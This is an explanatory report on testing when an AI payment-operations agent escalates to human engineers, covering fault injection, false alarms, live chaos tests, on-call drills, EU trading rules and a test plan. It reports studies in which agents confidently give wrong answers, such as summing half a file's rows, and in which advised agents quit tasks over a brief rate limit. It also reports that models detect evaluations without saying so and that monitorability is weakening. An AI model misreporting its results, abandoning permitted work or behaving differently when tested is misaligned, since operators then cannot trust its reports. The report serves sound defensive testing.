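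Xu switched off the step in which the restarted system checks with the target whether the action took effect. The system still produced no duplicates, but in all 100 crashes after the action, it couldn't determine whether the action had succeeded.

A unique payment number could therefore protect the shop's customers from double charges but still leave many payments in doubt. The test should confirm that the agent checks with the card processor and that the monitor pages an engineer when the processor can't answer. It should also break the log. In Xu's full design, faults in writing evidence left 75 of 100 trials unresolved, because the system did not mark an action complete without its evidence.

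Xu recorded the language models' proposals once and replayed them in every trial. A company can use the same method to test the software around its agent thousands of times without paying for new model calls. But a replay doesn't show what the model would do after an unfamiliar error.

### Faults that don't look like faults

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested six models in 1,920 trials with timeouts, missing tools, renamed parameters and plausible wrong values. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an explicit error, but in only 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. Telling the agents to check each result made no clear difference.

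The 58.8% figure overstates how often the agents noticed wrong values, because they also reported a problem in 26.8% of trials without an injected fault. If they reported problems at that rate regardless of what the tool returned, they noticed only about 44% of the wrong values. This estimate is rough because some of the trials without injected faults contained real errors.

If the shop relied on such an agent for detection, replacing 0.98 with 0.588 would lower the chain from 0.80 to 0.48. A test with only timeouts would miss this. The models were small or old by late 2026, so a company should measure its own agent instead of using these percentages.

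Kaynar and colleagues found a similar weakness in four agents, which confidently gave a wrong answer in between 6% and 26% of runs. When a tool returned incomplete data, the rate across all four was 38%. In one case, an agent added up half the rows in a file and reported revenue of 32,000 instead of 48,750. But when the system refused access, agents usually admitted that they had failed.

Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times ended with a false answer in 7% of runs, compared with 21% for those that repeated it once or not at all. The false answers mostly came from agents that had not detected the failure, and such agents never use up their recovery budget.

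Kaynar and colleagues added a second model as a monitor, along with programmed checks that compared the agent's answer with the tools' output. Together, these reduced false answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. Such checks can't catch a wrong total that matches an incomplete file, so the shop's tests should include files with missing payments and compare the agent's total with the processor's.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) makes it easier to test a fix. It records an agent's run, repeats it with one of 12 faults added, and repeats it again after the developer adds a fix. The best of five agents passed 105 of 120 scenarios and the weakest passed 77. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) provides 275 recorded runs for testing detection alone, with ten types of fault to identify and locate.

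### Testing for false alarms

A system that pages an engineer about everything would pass every test described so far. The company therefore also needs tests in which the correct result is no page, using healthy traffic and faults the agent can repair.

The agent can fix 990 of the shop's 1,000 incidents a year. If it needlessly calls a human for 5% of those 990, the engineers get about 50 needless calls and 10 real ones. To support the claim that the needless-call rate is below 1%, the shop needs to test the agent on 300 independent repairable faults and see no needless calls.

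Instructions meant to improve escalation can cause false alarms. In Gupta's main experiment, some agents got a list of unfinished steps and advice that included reporting the task as incomplete if a step remained blocked. Others got only a neutral invitation to take another turn. With the advice, GPT-4o mini finished 124 of 216 tasks, compared with 142 without it.

In 20 pairs of runs, the neutral version succeeded and the advised one failed. All 20 involved a request limit that would have lifted within one to five seconds, but each advised agent stopped and reported that it couldn't finish. Gupta can't tell which part of the advice caused the failures. In a separate experiment with the newer GPT-6.1 Sol, the advised version also did worse in 17 of 215 comparisons and better in none.

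A revised version raised the number of correct results on six related tasks from 142 to at least 161 out of 192. A company should test the exact wording of its escalation instructions, because a sensible-looking sentence can make an agent give up too soon.

### Breaking the live system on purpose

A test copy of the shop may have different permissions, less traffic or an old phone list. Chaos engineering avoids these differences by injecting faults into the live system. *A Chaos Engineering System for Live Analysis and Falsification of Exception-handling* (2018) describes the best-known example, Netflix's Chaos Monkey, which shuts down servers at random to check that the system replaces them. Amazon and Microsoft have also adopted the method, according to *LLM-Powered Fully Automated Chaos Engineering* (2025).

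Most such tools check whether a system survives a fault. *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations* (2026) points out that they don't measure how an AI agent responds to it. In an experiment that tests escalation, the expected result has to be that a human gets paged.

The shop could create test customers with its own cards and delay the processor's replies to their payments by six seconds. The monitor should count the timeouts, let the agent use its three attempts and then page the engineer. The test needs its own threshold because a few test payments won't push the shop's overall timeout rate above 5%, so the shop would have to check the real threshold separately, which it can do on a copy of the system.

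The script that stops card payments also needs a live test. The shop could run it on one of ten checkout servers for two minutes. If the shop handles 100 payments a minute, about 20 customers would have their orders saved as unpaid and charged later. Confirming that the script still works is worth that small delay, but the engineers should be able to cancel the test at once. They should use a copy of the system to test faults that could corrupt order records or charge customers twice.

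### Drills with the people on call

Only a drill can test acknowledgement and takeover. It should be unannounced, because an engineer who expects a page will answer faster than one who is asleep. The company can choose the times at random, including nights and holidays, and tell only one manager.

The drill page should look exactly like a real one. When the engineer accepts it, the system opens a copy of the shop with an injected fault and the usual handover message. The log then records when the engineer accepted the page, when they first did something that helped, and when they had the fault under control. If a real emergency starts during the drill, the monitor should end the drill and make it clear that the new page is real.

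Drills also give engineers practice. If five engineers share twelve drills a year, each gets two or three, in addition to about two difficult incidents. Many more drills would themselves become needless calls.

The problem in the San Francisco blackout was a shortage of people, which a drill with one fault and one engineer can't reveal. The company can test for such a shortage in simulation by sending requests from hundreds of systems into the real queue software and using measured human response times. It should also occasionally hold a drill in which the first person on the list is unavailable.

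### What EU law requires of trading firms

Financial regulators already require many of these tests. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) covers investment firms whose computers decide how to trade, and several of its rules would suit the shop:

- A firm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality".
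- After a set number of repeated executions, a trading system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This is a lockout.
- Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event.
- The firm must periodically test how staff reach each other in an emergency, including outside trading hours.
- Every year, the firm must review its systems and controls and write a validation report. It must also test its plans for disruption.

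The yearly review includes stress tests at twice the highest message and trading volumes of the previous six months. The kill function is one of the controls that must withstand these tests. The shop could test its paging system with twice the largest number of requests it has ever received at once.

A yearly test is a low minimum for a kill function. If hidden faults appeared at the earlier rate of 0.02 a month and only the yearly test revealed them, the function would be broken 12% of the time.

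Firms must also test again after substantial changes. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, suggests considering new tests after changes to the kill switch or alert triggers, or after retraining a machine-learning component. It also warns that many small adjustments can add up to a large, untested change.

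Rules alone don't guarantee good tests. *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the FCA, Britain's financial regulator, examined ten firms under the equivalent British rules. Some tested too narrow a range of market conditions, and some had no formal written test procedures. Firms that used other companies' algorithms relied on those companies' simulations. A shop that buys its agent could make the same mistake, since the supplier can't test the shop's phone list. The FCA's examples of good practice include making small live trades, watched closely by staff, before releasing an algorithm more widely.

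### Why AI agents need extra tests

An agent can respond differently to the same fault each time. In Kraishan's study, even two runs without injected faults ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. An agent that calls for help in 90% of runs with a particular fault will pass three tests in a row 73% of the time, so three passes are poor evidence that it will escalate reliably. A single failure to call for help is worth investigating.

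When the model version changes, the company has to repeat its tests of what the agent notices and when it asks for help. It can keep its results for the pager and the phone list, which don't depend on the model. The company should stay on one model version where the supplier allows it, so that the model can't be updated between tests.

A larger model may not cope better with tool failures. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (2026), a study of 1,350 test runs, the larger of two related models kept no larger share of its normal score when tools failed. The software framework around the model seemed to matter more, so changing the framework should also trigger new tests.

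Models may also behave differently because they suspect a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* reports that in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can also tell when they are being evaluated.

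Watching the agent more closely may not show whether escalation will fire. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that pre-release tests indicate that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In the technical report behind that article, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that some were weakening faster than they had expected.

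None of this shows that an operations agent asks for help more readily when it suspects a test. A slow card processor may look like ordinary work, and the agent may have no reason to behave differently. But test results alone can't rule out the possibility, which matters most for triggers that rely on the agent's own report, since a monitor that counts timeouts goes off regardless of what the agent believes.

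To check the agent's own reports, the company needs evidence from live use. An engineer can review a random sample of incidents that the agent closed without calling anyone and judge whether it should have called. Suppose the agent closes 990 incidents a year on its own and calls for help in 10 others, all of which needed it. If 3 of 100 sampled incidents needed a human, the agent probably missed about 30 over the year and called for help in only a quarter of the cases that needed it. Because the sample is small, the true number of misses could be anywhere from about 6 to 84. Even 6 misses would mean that the agent failed to call in more than a third of the cases that needed a human, regardless of its test results.

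### A test plan for the payment agent

| What the shop tests | Method | When | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules for changing phase | Model checker | Every change to the rules | Every path with three failed repairs leads to a page within 60 seconds |
| Detection and decision | At least 300 runs on a copy of the shop, with as many different faults as possible, including wrong and missing data | Every change to the monitor, model, instructions or framework | No missed page; each fault confirmed to have taken effect |
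| False alarms | 300 repairable faults and a week of healthy traffic | Together with the detection tests | No more than three needless pages |
| Agent's own requests for help | Review of 100 live incidents that the agent closed | First month after a model change, then every three months | Any missed request leads to a new rule or outside check |
| Notification | Test page by every route | Start of each shift | Page arrives within one minute |
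| Stopping card payments | Live test on one checkout server | Monthly | No new charges from that server after 60 seconds |
| Acknowledgement and takeover | Unannounced drill on a copy of the shop | Monthly, at random times | Engineer accepts within 10 minutes, enters a first action within another 10, and has control within two hours |
| Whole chain | Live fault with test customers, ending with a real page | Every three months and after major changes | An engineer gets control without help from the test team |

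A small shop could start with the test page, the payment stop and one drill, which need no special software. If a test fails or is overdue, the monitor should keep the agent from installing releases until the shop has fixed the problem and passed the test.
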